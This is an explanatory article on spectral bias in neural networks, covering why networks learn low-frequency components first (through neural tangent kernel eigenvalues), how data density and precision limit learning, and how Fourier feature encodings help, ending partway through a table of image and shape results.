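# Spectral bias and Fourier features: why neural networks learn some functions slowly, and what this means for AI scaling

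## What does it mean that networks learn low frequencies first?

Spectral bias is the tendency of a neural network to learn some components of a function faster than others. In the classic case, also called the frequency principle, the network fits the slowly varying part of its target early in training and the rapidly varying part late. Sometimes training stops before the network has fit the rapidly varying part. Two groups found the effect independently in 2018, according to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), and most work since then has tried to explain or weaken it.

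### Taking a function apart

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (such as a single number or all the pixel values of an image) and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, which may number a few thousand or many billions. The training data consist of inputs xᵢ paired with the outputs yᵢ that the network should give. A loss L measures how far the network's outputs are from these targets. In most of the experiments below, the loss is the mean squared error, L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent calculates how L would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the step size. It repeats this thousands of times. The residual at any point in training is the target minus the current output. Spectral bias concerns the order in which parts of the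 residual shrink during training.

Fourier analysis expresses a function as a sum of sine and cosine waves, each with a frequency (how fast it oscillates) and an amplitude (how tall it is). For example, the target sin(x) + sin(10x) combines a broad wave with a ripple of the same height that oscillates ten times as fast. Over a full period, each wave contributes 1/2 to the target's mean square. A network that outputs zero everywhere therefore has a mean squared error of 1, and a network that has learned exactly one of the waves has an error of 1/2, whichever wave it is. The loss doesn't show which wave the network has learned, but a Fourier transform of the residual (the target minus the network's output) does. If the network has learned the broad wave, the residual is sin(10x), and its transform has a single spike at frequency 10. A network with spectral bias comes close to this state partway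 through training.

*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) similarly describes the low-frequency components of the residual as generally decaying much faster than the high-frequency ones. It also reports that in many situations a noticeable high-frequency residual remains after the loss has mostly levelled off. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the ripple.

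### The founding experiments

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network to fit a sum of ten sine waves, and it learned the low frequencies first, then the higher ones in order. The waves had frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 on the interval from 0 to 1, with random phases. The network had six layers of 256 ReLUs, units that pass a positive input through unchanged and output zero otherwise, so its output is made of straight segments joined at kinks. The training set held 200 evenly spaced points, which gives four points per oscillation for the fastest wave and is enough to determine all ten. Training ran for 80,000 steps on the full set, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every 100 steps, the researchers took the Fourier transform of the network's output and compared its amplitude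 at each of the ten frequencies with the target's, averaging over ten runs.

This order might still have been a quirk of the target, in which all the waves had equal amplitudes, so Rahaman and colleagues repeated the run with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Squared error grows with the square of amplitude, so the fastest wave now contributed a hundred times as much to the initial loss as the slowest. The network still learned the slow waves first. This is probably the most telling result in the paper, because a procedure that reduced the largest error first would have started with the fast waves.

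They also tested how well the learned waves withstand changes to the network's weights. After training a network on waves of equal height with frequencies from 10 to 50, they shifted its weights by a fixed distance in each of 100 random directions. The high-frequency waves degraded much more than the low-frequency ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that a fast wave requires many weights to be finely tuned together, so the settings that produce one occupy only a small volume in the space of all possible weights. The result describes the network at the end of training, so it is consistent with high frequencies being learned slowly but doesn't explain why.

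A full Fourier transform in hundreds of dimensions takes too much computation, so Rahaman and colleagues tested real images indirectly. They took two of the ten digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and set the target to 0 for one digit and 1 for the other. They then added noise to the targets, but not the images, in the form of a wave, β sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the image's vector of pixel values. They scored the network on separate images without noise in the targets. Low-frequency noise clearly worsened the score, and larger amplitudes worsened it more. High-frequency noise barely affected the best score the network reached, even at larger amplitudes. With this noise, the validation loss dipped early, when the network had fitted the digits but not yet the noise, and rose again as the network fitted the noise.

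In a follow-up run, the noise consisted of the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, which are patterns over the data that resemble sine waves of rising frequency, with the higher frequencies weighted more heavily. The validation loss was lowest around the 200th iteration, when the network matched the clean target. The validation images in this run were the training images with clean targets, so the result shows when the network began to fit the noise, but little about how it would perform on unseen digits. The paper also includes a theorem on how the spectrum of a ReLU network falls off with frequency, and experiments on how the shape of the data changes the difficulty of the task.

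The other founding paper is *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (Xu, Zhang and Xiao, 2018). They trained a network on sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 to make a staircase and sampled at 600 points between −10 and 10. The network had four hidden layers (three of 200 units, one of 100) with the smooth, S-shaped tanh activation. For each peak in the target's spectrum, they tracked the relative error, which is the gap between the network's Fourier coefficient and the target's, divided by the size of the target's. The errors vanished in order from low frequency to high, even though the wave with the highest frequency of the main three again had the largest amplitude. They report the same order for simpler targets such as |x| and x², for ReLU as well as tanh, and for plain gradient descent as well as Adam. The result for plain gradient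 descent matters because Rahaman and colleagues had relied on Adam.

Xu and his co-authors objected that adding noise to MNIST contaminates the labels, so their own test left the labels unchanged. They projected each image onto the direction along which the images vary most, and took the Fourier transform along that line. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a fully connected network and a convolutional one learned the low frequencies first. But a single direction in a space of 784 dimensions is weak evidence. A follow-up paper, *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), added a test that covers every direction at once. It replaces each label with a weighted average of the labels of nearby images, and treats this smoothed version as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. Over a wide range of smoothing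 widths, the error in the low-frequency part fell much faster, both for a fully connected network on MNIST and, on CIFAR10, for a small convolutional network and VGG16, a well-known 16-layer image classifier. The test is coarse because it divides the whole spectrum into only two parts, but its result is much harder to dismiss as an accident of one direction.

An iterative method can resolve fine details before the broad outline. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues applied the Jacobi method, a standard iterative scheme for solving systems of linear equations, to a one-dimensional Poisson equation, which is common in physics and engineering. The high frequencies converged faster than the low ones. When they trained a neural network on the same equation, the low frequencies converged first. They got a good solution fastest by training the network first and then passing its output to the Jacobi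 method at the right moment.

Both groups thought the ordering was related to why networks generalize to data they have not seen. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 300 noisy samples of a rounded sine wave. The test loss fell and then rose. At the turning point, the network had captured the one dominant frequency peak and little of the higher-frequency noise, so stopping early helped. The same tendency is harmful when the target is mostly high frequency. Their 2019 example is the parity function, which multiplies ten inputs that are each +1 or −1. Changing any one input flips the answer, so the function varies as fast as possible. A network trained on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs learned a function whose spectrum was wrong at almost every frequency. Xu and colleagues attribute this to aliasing, in which sparse samples of a fast-varying function contain spurious low-frequency components,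 which the network fits first.

### The frequency of a function and the detail in an image

"Low frequencies first" refers to the frequency of the function a network learns, not the frequencies in its input images, so the experiments don't establish that a network learns blurry shapes before textures. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The function takes 784 pixel values and returns one number. A crisp digit has plenty of high-frequency content as an image because neighbouring pixels differ sharply in brightness. The function's frequency depends on how much the output changes when one pixel is altered slightly. If the output hardly changes, the function varies slowly there, however sharp the picture. If a tiny alteration flips the answer, as happens with adversarial examples (images changed slightly to fool a classifier), the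 function has strong high-frequency components, and it can have them even when the digit is blurred.

The two notions of frequency are easy to confuse because they appear in the same papers. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), for instance, studies the frequency components of input images and cites the theory of spectral bias as related work. Convolutional networks can cause the same confusion because their filters shape the spectrum of the image, not that of the model function, as Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral methods*.

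The two notions of frequency coincide in one setting, where the network's input is a position in a picture, given as two coordinates, and its output is the brightness at that position. The picture is then the function being learned, so fine detail in it is high frequency in both senses. Xu and colleagues trained a tanh network this way on every other column of pixels in a photograph, and its output began as a blur and sharpened during training. Fourier features, an input encoding that replaces the raw coordinates with sines and cosines of them, are a remedy for slow learning in problems of this kind.

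Networks do not always learn low frequencies first. In the photograph experiment just described, the initial weights were small, with a standard deviation of 0.08. When Xu and colleagues raised this to 1, the network still fitted the training pixels, but the frequencies converged in no clear order and the output on the withheld pixels was very noisy. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, kinked activation functions such as ReLU also weaken the bias, which makes it more impressive that Rahaman and colleagues found it so plainly in ReLU networks.

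### Three uses of "spectral"

So far "spectral" has referred to the spectrum of the learned function, meaning its waves and their frequencies. Researchers also use the word for two other things, and arguments about large models often switch between these meanings.

One of them is the spectrum of a kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similarly a learner treats two inputs, and so how much learning about one changes its output on the other. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the kernel for a network trained by gradient descent, and it is the dominant framework for explaining spectral bias. On a given set of data, a kernel has modes, which are independent patterns of outputs, and each mode has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works for a single small step of gradient descent. Each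 mode lowers the loss by an amount proportional to its eigenvalue times the square of the loss gradient's component along that mode (for squared error, the gradient is in effect the residual). A large error in a mode with a tiny eigenvalue therefore shrinks very slowly. The paper calls the many modes with small eigenvalues the spectral tail.

In the classic experiments, the modes with large eigenvalues are the low-frequency waves, so "low frequencies first" and "large eigenvalues first" describe the same learning order. With other input features, the two orders can differ. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) considers a one-dimensional input that passes through a layer of random Fourier features before it reaches the network. The network learns low frequencies first when the frequencies in that layer are centred on zero, but when they are centred on some other value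 μ, it learns frequencies near μ before the low ones. The paper concludes that the underlying bias is towards the principal modes of the data, and that the preference for low frequencies depends on the dataset and the features. If that is right, "low frequencies first" is a special case of "large eigenvalues first", which still makes sense for data such as text, where frequency in this sense has no obvious meaning.

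The remaining use concerns the matrices inside the network. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does their gradient, so both have a spectrum in this sense. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reviews the case of a two-layer network with no nonlinearity. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, from the largest singular value to the smallest, and it learns a component with singular value s after a time proportional to 1/s. This network can only compute linear functions, so it has no ripples to learn late, but it still learns in a spectral order.

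Muon, a recent optimizer, changes this spectrum directly. It keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to 1, or close to 1. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) describes the resulting update spectrum as flat. In the simplified version that Dragutinović and colleagues analyse, all components grow at the same speed, and the small ones finish first because they have less growing to do. Flattening the singular values of an update does not necessarily speed up the slow modes of the kernel or the fast waves of the function, although the word "spectrum" is used for all three.

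### From ten sine waves to large models

*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that spectral bias can act as a form of regularization, favoring simple solutions, but is a hindrance in scientific and engineering problems that need an accurate high-frequency solution. The early evidence for the bias comes from one-dimensional curves, handwritten digits and small photographs, and from networks that are tiny by current standards. Nikolaou and colleagues make a much broader claim, based on experiments that include small language models. They argue that bigger models may reach a lower loss because they keep learning in the spectral tail, where the signals are too weak for smaller models to use. If they are right, the order in which networks learn frequencies affects what developers gain from more compute. This raises the question of whether spectral bias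 matters only in small curve-fitting problems or also limits what large models can learn quickly.

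## Why are high frequencies learned slowly?

When gradient descent corrects a network's output on one training example, it also shifts the output on similar inputs. The network learns quickly if the target is nearly the same at neighbouring inputs, because their corrections add up, and slowly if the target rises at one input and falls at the next, because the corrections largely cancel. Using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), we can calculate the separate rate at which each pattern in the residual decays.

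### From one gradient step to separate modes

Take N training inputs and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors, which differs from the mean squared error only by a constant factor. Write rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ) for the residual at input i, and ∇f(xᵢ) for the list of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on the output at xᵢ. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

Δθ = η Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ).

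If the step is small, the output at xᵢ changes by approximately ∇f(xᵢ)·Δθ. This is the linearization on which the argument rests. Substituting the step into it gives

Δf(xᵢ) ≈ η Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ, where K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and its entry for two inputs is large when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction. The target is fixed, so any increase in an output lowers its residual by the same amount. The vector of residuals therefore follows r(t+1) ≈ (I − ηK) r(t), where I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate.

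In this form every residual depends on every other. The eigenvectors of K separate them. K is a symmetric N × N matrix, so it has N perpendicular eigenvectors vₖ with K vₖ = λₖ vₖ, and these are the modes. Let cₖ be the amount of mode k in the residual. Then each cₖ evolves on its own:

cₖ(t) = (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ cₖ(0) ≈ exp(−ηλₖt) cₖ(0),

where the exponential is a good approximation as long as ηλₖ is small.

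An example with two inputs shows why fast-varying modes are learned slowly. Suppose K is 1 for each input with itself and 0.98 between the two, because they lie close together. One mode is (1, 1), which is the error the inputs share, and its eigenvalue is 1.98. The other is (1, −1), which is the difference between their errors, and its eigenvalue is 0.02. The shared error therefore shrinks 99 times as fast as the difference. A rapidly varying target differs a lot between neighbouring inputs, so most of its error is in slow modes like (1, −1).

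Under this formula, the time a mode takes to shrink to 1% of its starting size doesn't depend on that size. This fits an experiment by Rahaman and colleagues in which the network learned the low-frequency waves first, even though the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one.

A larger learning rate speeds up every mode, but only up to a limit. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* gives this limit as η < 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Above it, the fastest mode overshoots and grows. At the best stable learning rate, mode k therefore needs on the order of λ_max/λₖ steps. Because this number depends on the spread of the eigenvalues and not their overall size, the natural thing to try is preconditioning, which rescales the steps direction by direction.

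### How fast the eigenvalues fall

So far nothing connects small eigenvalues to high frequencies except the example with two inputs. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, made the connection exact for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs lie evenly around a circle. They trained only the first layer in their analysis and kept the output weights fixed at +1 or −1. For a very wide network with bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its input), the kernel then depends only on the angle φ between two inputs:

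K(φ) = (1/4π)(1 + cos φ)(π − |φ|).

The modes of any such kernel are sines and cosines, with mode k oscillating k times around the circle. For odd k ≥ 3, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1/k². For even k, they are proportional to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)², which approaches 1/k² as k grows. The eigenvalues decay at this rate because |φ| gives the kernel a kink at φ = 0, and the Fourier components of a function with a kink fall off as 1/k².

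If λₖ = 1/k², η = 1 and time is continuous, the error in mode k shrinks as exp(−t/k²). It reaches 1% of its initial value at t = k² ln 100 ≈ 4.6k², which is about 4.6 time units for k = 1, 460 for k = 10 and 46,000 for k = 100. For the target sin(x) + sin(10x), the network has learned 99% of sin(x) after 4.6 units, but sin(10x) still has 95% of its initial error. The mean squared error has by then dropped from 1 to about 0.46, almost all of it from sin(10x), which takes another 456 units to reach 99%.

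Basri and his co-authors tested the quadratic law on four kinds of network trained on 1,001 points, counting a wave as learned once the fitting error fell to 5%. Learning time grew as k^2.15 for a two-layer network without bias terms, k^1.94 for both a two-layer network with them and a network with five hidden layers, and k^2.11 for a residual network with ten hidden layers, which has connections that skip over layers. The agreement for the deep networks is more impressive because the theory covers only two layers. In another run, the target combined waves with k = 4 and k = 14, and the network fitted the k = 4 wave after 50 passes through the data and the full function after about 22,000. That gap is far larger than the factor of about 12 that the quadratic law gives, presumably because the two times don't refer to the same standard of fit.

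The same paper gives an early counterexample to the rule that networks learn low frequencies first. Without bias terms, a two-layer ReLU network on the circle can't represent odd frequencies of 3 or more, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, where z/2 contributes only frequency 1 and |z|/2 contributes only even frequencies. Such a network can learn cos(4θ) but not cos(3θ), even though cos(3θ) has the lower frequency. With its first layer frozen and its output weights fitted to 51 samples of cos(3θ), the network matched every sample using only even frequencies, but its output between the samples was badly wrong. Adding bias terms lets the network represent these odd frequencies.

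### A power of frequency or an exponential?

The slowdown is steeper when the input has more than two coordinates. Let d be the number of coordinates, so that the circle has d = 2 and the ordinary sphere has d = 3. (The 2019 paper counts the dimension of the surface itself, which makes the circle d = 1.) For data spread evenly over such a sphere, the modes are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) report in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* that the eigenvalues of these modes fall as 1/k^d, so learning takes a number of steps proportional to k^d. They also credit the rates for even data to 2019 work by Bietti and Mairal and by Cao and colleagues. In their experiments, deep, fully connected networks followed the same k^d law at high frequencies, although the deeper networks seemed to learn the lower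 frequencies faster than shallow ones.

For ReLU networks in the kernel regime, the time needed to learn frequency k grows as a power of k when d is fixed. It grows exponentially in d, because each extra coordinate multiplies the time by k. Popular accounts often describe high frequencies as exponentially slow to learn, which is wrong for these networks if it means exponential in frequency. The table gives the time to reach 1% error under each law, with the eigenvalue of the k = 1 mode set to 1 and η = 1.

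| Eigenvalue of mode k | Setting | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k² | ReLU, d = 2 | 4.6 | 460 | 46,000 |
| 1/k³ | ReLU, d = 3 | 4.6 | 4,600 | 4.6 million |
| 1/k¹⁰ | ReLU, d = 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |
| e^(1−k) | exponential decay | 4.6 | 37,000 | 4.6 × 10⁴³ |

The power law in ten dimensions gives a far longer training time than the exponential at k = 10, and a far shorter one at k = 100. Both can make a frequency impossible to learn in practice, which may be why people confused them.

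With smooth activation functions, the eigenvalues do fall exponentially in k. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies*, studied networks with one hidden layer through the Gram matrix, which records how much the outputs of each pair of hidden units overlap. If only the output weights are trained, this matrix acts as the kernel, and the error in mode k again decays as exp(−λₖt). For ReLU units with a single input, its eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴, which is steeper than the 1/k² above because a different layer is being trained. For tanh, sine and other analytic activations, which are infinitely smooth in a strict sense, the eigenvalues fall exponentially. In a test with 512 hidden units and a narrow spike as the target, ReLU gave the best fit of the activations the team compared, both when they solved for the output weights directly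 and when they trained all the weights with Adam.

The exponential law doesn't rule out smooth activations, because the scale of the initial weights also matters. Zhang and colleagues drew the hidden weights from the range −s to s and found that the eigenvalues fell more slowly when s was larger. With sine and tanh units, the fit improved when s was half the number of units or equal to it, but got worse again when s was one and a half times that number. This plausibly explains why larger initial weights destroyed the low-to-high order of learning in the photograph experiment by Xu and colleagues.

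A steep fall in the eigenvalues can even help. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used small networks to reconstruct functions from theoretical physics that are known to satisfy a symmetry equation. They also supplied two other facts about each function, but infinitely many solutions still fit. Networks with tanh or GELU units (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) usually found the physically correct solution to within a few percent, apparently because it is among the smoothest. ReLU networks gave less smooth functions and worse results.

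Zhang and his co-authors show that, for a two-layer ReLU network, the share of weight settings that approximate an oscillating target to a given accuracy shrinks exponentially as the target's frequency rises. Randomly chosen starting weights are therefore very unlikely to be near a good solution for a high-frequency target, though this alone doesn't determine how long learning takes. The result agrees with the finding of Rahaman and colleagues that small random changes to the weights damage high-frequency components most.

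### The spectrum of a ReLU network and the shape of the data

Rahaman and colleagues analyzed the function that the network computes directly, without using a kernel. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and is linear within each region. They used this to prove that the Fourier transform of the network's function is a sum of terms that fall as powers of the frequency k. In almost all directions, the transform falls as k^−(d+1), where d is the number of input coordinates. In directions perpendicular to the boundaries between regions, it can fall as slowly as k^−2. The theorem holds for networks of any width and depth.

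The decay by itself describes which functions a network can represent easily. To explain the order of learning, they use the size of the terms. The number of linear regions times the network's maximum slope limits how large the terms can be, and the maximum slope can't exceed the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. Training increases the weights only gradually, so large high-frequency components can appear only later in training. In their ten-wave experiment, the stretching factors rose as the network fitted the higher-frequency waves. They also show that the residual at frequency k changes at a rate that falls as a power of k. These results are upper limits on speed for very high frequencies, so they are less informative than the NTK's prediction of an actual learning time, but they don't require the kernel to stay fixed.

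Frequency in these results means frequency in the network's input space. Real data often occupy only a thin, curved part of that space, and the frequency measured along the data can be quite different. Rahaman and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by placing 1,000 points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The curve's distance from the centre was 1 + ½ sin(2πLz), where z runs from 0 to 1 along the curve and L is the number of petals, so L = 0 gives a circle. They trained the network to fit a sum of ten waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. As they increased L, the bias towards low frequencies clearly weakened and the training error fell faster. The same happened in a classification task, in which the network predicted whether a single wave was above or below a threshold.

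A curve shaped like a flower with 20 petals shows why. The distance from the centre is a simple, slowly varying function of position in the plane, but it rises and falls 20 times in one trip around the curve. The network can therefore produce a fast wave along the curve from a slow function of its inputs. In general, the frequency along the curve is the frequency in the input space multiplied by how fast the curve moves through that space. The data do not determine the network's output away from the curve. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights both fitted the 20-petal data almost perfectly, yet disagreed widely elsewhere in the plane. If a curve with many bends makes fast waves easier to learn, one can bend the data on purpose, which is in effect what Fourier features do.

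### Uneven data

The eigenvalue rates above assume that the data cover the circle or sphere evenly. In their 2020 paper, Basri and colleagues worked out what happens on the circle when the density p of training points is constant within each of several arcs but differs between them. They found that the modes satisfy

v″ = −(p/πλ) v.

Where a mode v has local frequency κ, it satisfies v″ = −κ²v, so its eigenvalue is λ = p/(πκ²), where p is the local density of training points. Since λ is constant within a mode, the local frequency is proportional to the square root of the density. If one arc has four times as many points as another of the same length, the same mode oscillates twice as fast there. The learning time is proportional to 1/λ, so it is also proportional to κ²/p. For a pure wave around the whole circle, "Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density" proves that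 the time grows at most as κ² divided by the lowest density anywhere. The paper's experiments suggest κ^d divided by the lowest density in higher dimensions, but it does not prove this.

In an arc with a hundredth of the data, the network takes as long to learn frequency κ as it takes to learn frequency 10κ in the dense arc. It therefore learns low frequencies first within each arc, but not across the whole input space. In one example, half the circle had dense data and half had sparse data, and the target combined a slow wave and a fast one. The network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half. If the fast wave had been noise, stopping training early could not have kept the network from fitting noise in the dense half while still letting it learn the slow wave everywhere.

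*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extends the proof of the bias beyond arcs of constant density. It treats the training points as a quadrature rule, a weighted sum that approximates an integral, and shows that networks still learn low frequencies faster when the data is nonuniform. This matters because most real training sets are highly clustered.

### Limits that more training cannot remove

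With exact arithmetic, the error in every mode with a positive eigenvalue would eventually shrink to zero. But computers round numbers, and a mode is lost if its eigenvalue is below the rounding error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a two-layer ReLU network with one input can stably capture about 24 modes in single precision (about seven significant digits) and about 1,351 in double precision (about sixteen). With three inputs, it can capture about 6 and 55 modes in each direction, and with ten inputs, about 2 and 5. These estimates ignore constant factors, so only their rough size is meaningful. Once the network is wide enough, they don't depend on its width.

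One of their experiments shows that the problem comes from the building blocks, not from the functions they can build. They fitted the curve arctan(25x), which rises sharply in the middle, first with ReLU units whose kinks were fixed and then with "hat" functions, the narrow triangular bumps that engineers use in the finite element method. With kinks at the same places, both sets can produce exactly the same functions. In single precision with 1,000 units, the hats gave a mean squared error of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the ReLUs 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, about a million times worse. A network with 100 ReLUs did slightly better than the one with 1,000. In double precision, the hats and ReLUs did equally well.

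Two ReLUs with nearby kinks are almost identical over most of the interval, so the fit has to represent fine detail as a small difference between large, similar quantities. Numerical analysts call such a problem ill-conditioned. Hats avoid it because they barely overlap. In this test, the researchers solved for the output weights directly, without gradient descent, so ill-conditioning limits accuracy even when training time is unlimited. Ill-conditioning also filters out noise. On noisy data, when the solver discarded eigenvalues below a suitable cut-off, the ReLU fits had errors less than a tenth as large as those of the hat fits. These results are for networks with a single hidden layer, and Zhang and his co-authors leave open whether adding layers avoids the problem.

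### Does the explanation survive a changing kernel?

The exponential law needs the kernel to stay the same throughout training. The theorem that Basri and colleagues relied on in 2019 guarantees this only for networks whose width grows at least as the seventh power of the number of training points. For their 1,001 points, that power is about 10²¹. Their shallow networks had only 4,000 hidden units, yet the predicted learning times still matched the measured ones. The theory therefore works far outside the conditions under which anyone has proved it, at least for simple targets on a circle. Basri and colleagues left open whether it is relevant to large practical systems. In their 2020 paper, they added that NTK models still perform somewhat worse than ordinary networks, so the fixed kernel probably leaves out something important.

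Zhang and colleagues proved a result that allows the hidden layer to change during training. For a two-layer ReLU network with one input, they showed that gradient descent needs at least on the order of m steps to halve the error in mode m, and at least on the order of m² steps under stricter conditions on width and weights. The proof doesn't require infinite width or convergence, so slow learning of high frequencies isn't just an artefact of freezing the kernel. But these are lower bounds, so a changing kernel could still alter the exponent, which is how feature learning can matter for scaling laws.

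*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* raises a different challenge, about what the bias is towards. It considers networks with smooth activations, taking first the width and then the depth to infinity. If the initial weights have a particular critical scale, the NTK becomes proportional to the correlation matrix of the outputs, which measures how similarly the untrained network responds to each pair of inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this matrix is close to the correlation matrix of the inputs. The kernel's modes are then approximately the principal modes of the data, the patterns along which the examples vary most, and the network learns the strongest of them first.

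In the paper's example of random Fourier features centred on a frequency μ, with a spread of σ, the eigenvalue for frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 10 and σ = 3, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 130 times the one at frequency 0, so the network learns the ripple long before the average level.

This shows that gradient descent has no built-in preference for low frequencies. It is less clear that it generally favors the "principal modes of the data" instead. If the inputs are points on a circle, given by their two coordinates, the correlation between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which contains only frequency 1. The data's principal modes therefore can't determine an order for frequencies 2, 3 and 4, yet a ReLU network learns them in a definite order, which comes from the network's own kernel. The paper avoids this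 difficulty by assuming inputs with many coordinates and by first passing simple inputs through a layer of sine waves. Its result, too, is best treated as a special case, in which the kernel's modes come from the inputs and the network itself adds little.

The flower experiment suggests how to reconcile the two descriptions. When the network's inputs are sine waves with frequencies near μ, a ripple of frequency μ is almost a linear function of those inputs. It therefore varies slowly with the inputs, even though it varies quickly with the original coordinate. On this view, the network is still biased toward functions that vary slowly with its inputs, and which functions do so depends on how the inputs are chosen.

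Even in the infinite-width theory, the fixed kernel has only been established for networks whose number of outputs stays constant as their width grows. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* notes that language models and vision transformers (image models built on the same architecture) are closer to the case where the number of outputs grows with the width. For that case, the paper's analysis doesn't assume a fixed kernel, and the simple exponential law for each mode is unproven.

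## What do Fourier features change, and what do they cost?

Fourier features make rapid variations in a function easier to learn by giving a network sines and cosines of its input coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) explained the effect with the NTK in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* and tested it on pictures, 3D shapes and medical scans. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the range of frequencies. If the range is too low, the network still misses fine detail, and if it is too high, the network matches the training points but oscillates wrongly between them.

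### The mapping and its kernel

Let v be a list of d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Tancik and colleagues draw a matrix B with m rows and d columns, taking each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and hold it fixed during training. In place of v, the network receives the 2m numbers

γ(v) = [cos(2πBv), sin(2πBv)].

Each row b of B sets the direction and frequency of one wave. With a single coordinate v and b = 10, for instance, the network receives cos(20πv) and sin(20πv).

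Because cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β, the dot product of two encoded inputs is

γ(v)·γ(v′) = Σⱼ cos(2πbⱼ·(v − v′)),

which depends only on the difference v − v′. All encoded inputs also have the same length, √m, because cos² + sin² = 1 for every wave. They therefore lie on a sphere, where the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the dot product. It follows that the composed kernel, meaning the kernel of the encoding and the network together, depends only on v − v′ as well.

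When a network receives raw coordinates, its kernel depends on how far the inputs are from the origin as well as how far apart they are. Tancik and colleagues trained networks to fit a bell curve, and the plain network did well when the curve was centred on zero but struggled with shifted copies. With the input encoded as a single sine and cosine, the network fitted the curve equally well wherever it was centred. This matters for images because an object may appear anywhere in them.

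The kernel's width depends on σ. With many random waves, the average of the cosines approaches exp(−2π²σ²‖v − v′‖²), a bell curve of width 1/(2πσ). This width is about 0.16 for σ = 1 and 0.016 for σ = 10. A narrow kernel confines each correction to the closest neighbours, so opposite corrections at nearby inputs no longer cancel. The layers after the encoding change the kernel's exact shape, but a larger σ still makes it narrower.

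Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 to approximate kernel methods with less computation. A kernel that depends only on the difference between its two inputs is an average of cosines over some distribution of frequencies. A random sample of those cosines therefore approximates the kernel, and a linear model trained on the sampled features approximates the kernel method. Tancik and colleagues later replaced the linear model with a neural network.

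An unexplained success in computer graphics prompted their work. In *NeRF*, Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to map a location and a viewing direction to a colour and a density, and used it to render a scene from new viewpoints. The network worked much better with a "positional encoding" of the coordinates. This encoding consists of sine and cosine pairs, each with twice the frequency of the pair before it (*Is Vanilla MLP in Neural Radiance Field Enough for Few-shot View Synthesis?*, 2024). The original system used ten pairs for each location coordinate and four for each direction coordinate (*Neural Radiance Field in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Ten pairs for each of the three location coordinates give 60 numbers, and the fastest wave oscillates 512 times as fast as the slowest.

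Tancik and colleagues trained networks on pictures of plain stripes at various angles. The positional encoding did worse on slanted stripes than on vertical or horizontal ones, because all of its waves run along the coordinate axes. Random Fourier features did about equally well at every angle, since the rows of B point in all directions.

### Pictures, shapes and scans

For the image tests, Tancik and colleagues trained a separate network on a quarter of the pixels in each 512 × 512 image and measured its error on the other pixels. Each network had four layers of 256 ReLUs and trained for 2,000 steps. They chose σ using 16 images and reported results on 16 others. The other tasks followed a similar plan, and all scores in the table are averages on test data.

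| Task | Raw coordinates | Positional encoding | Random Fourier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (dB) | 19.32 | 24.95 | 25.57 |
| Images of text (dB) | 18.40 | 27.57 | 30.47 |
| 3D shapes (overlap, maximum 1) | 0.864 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
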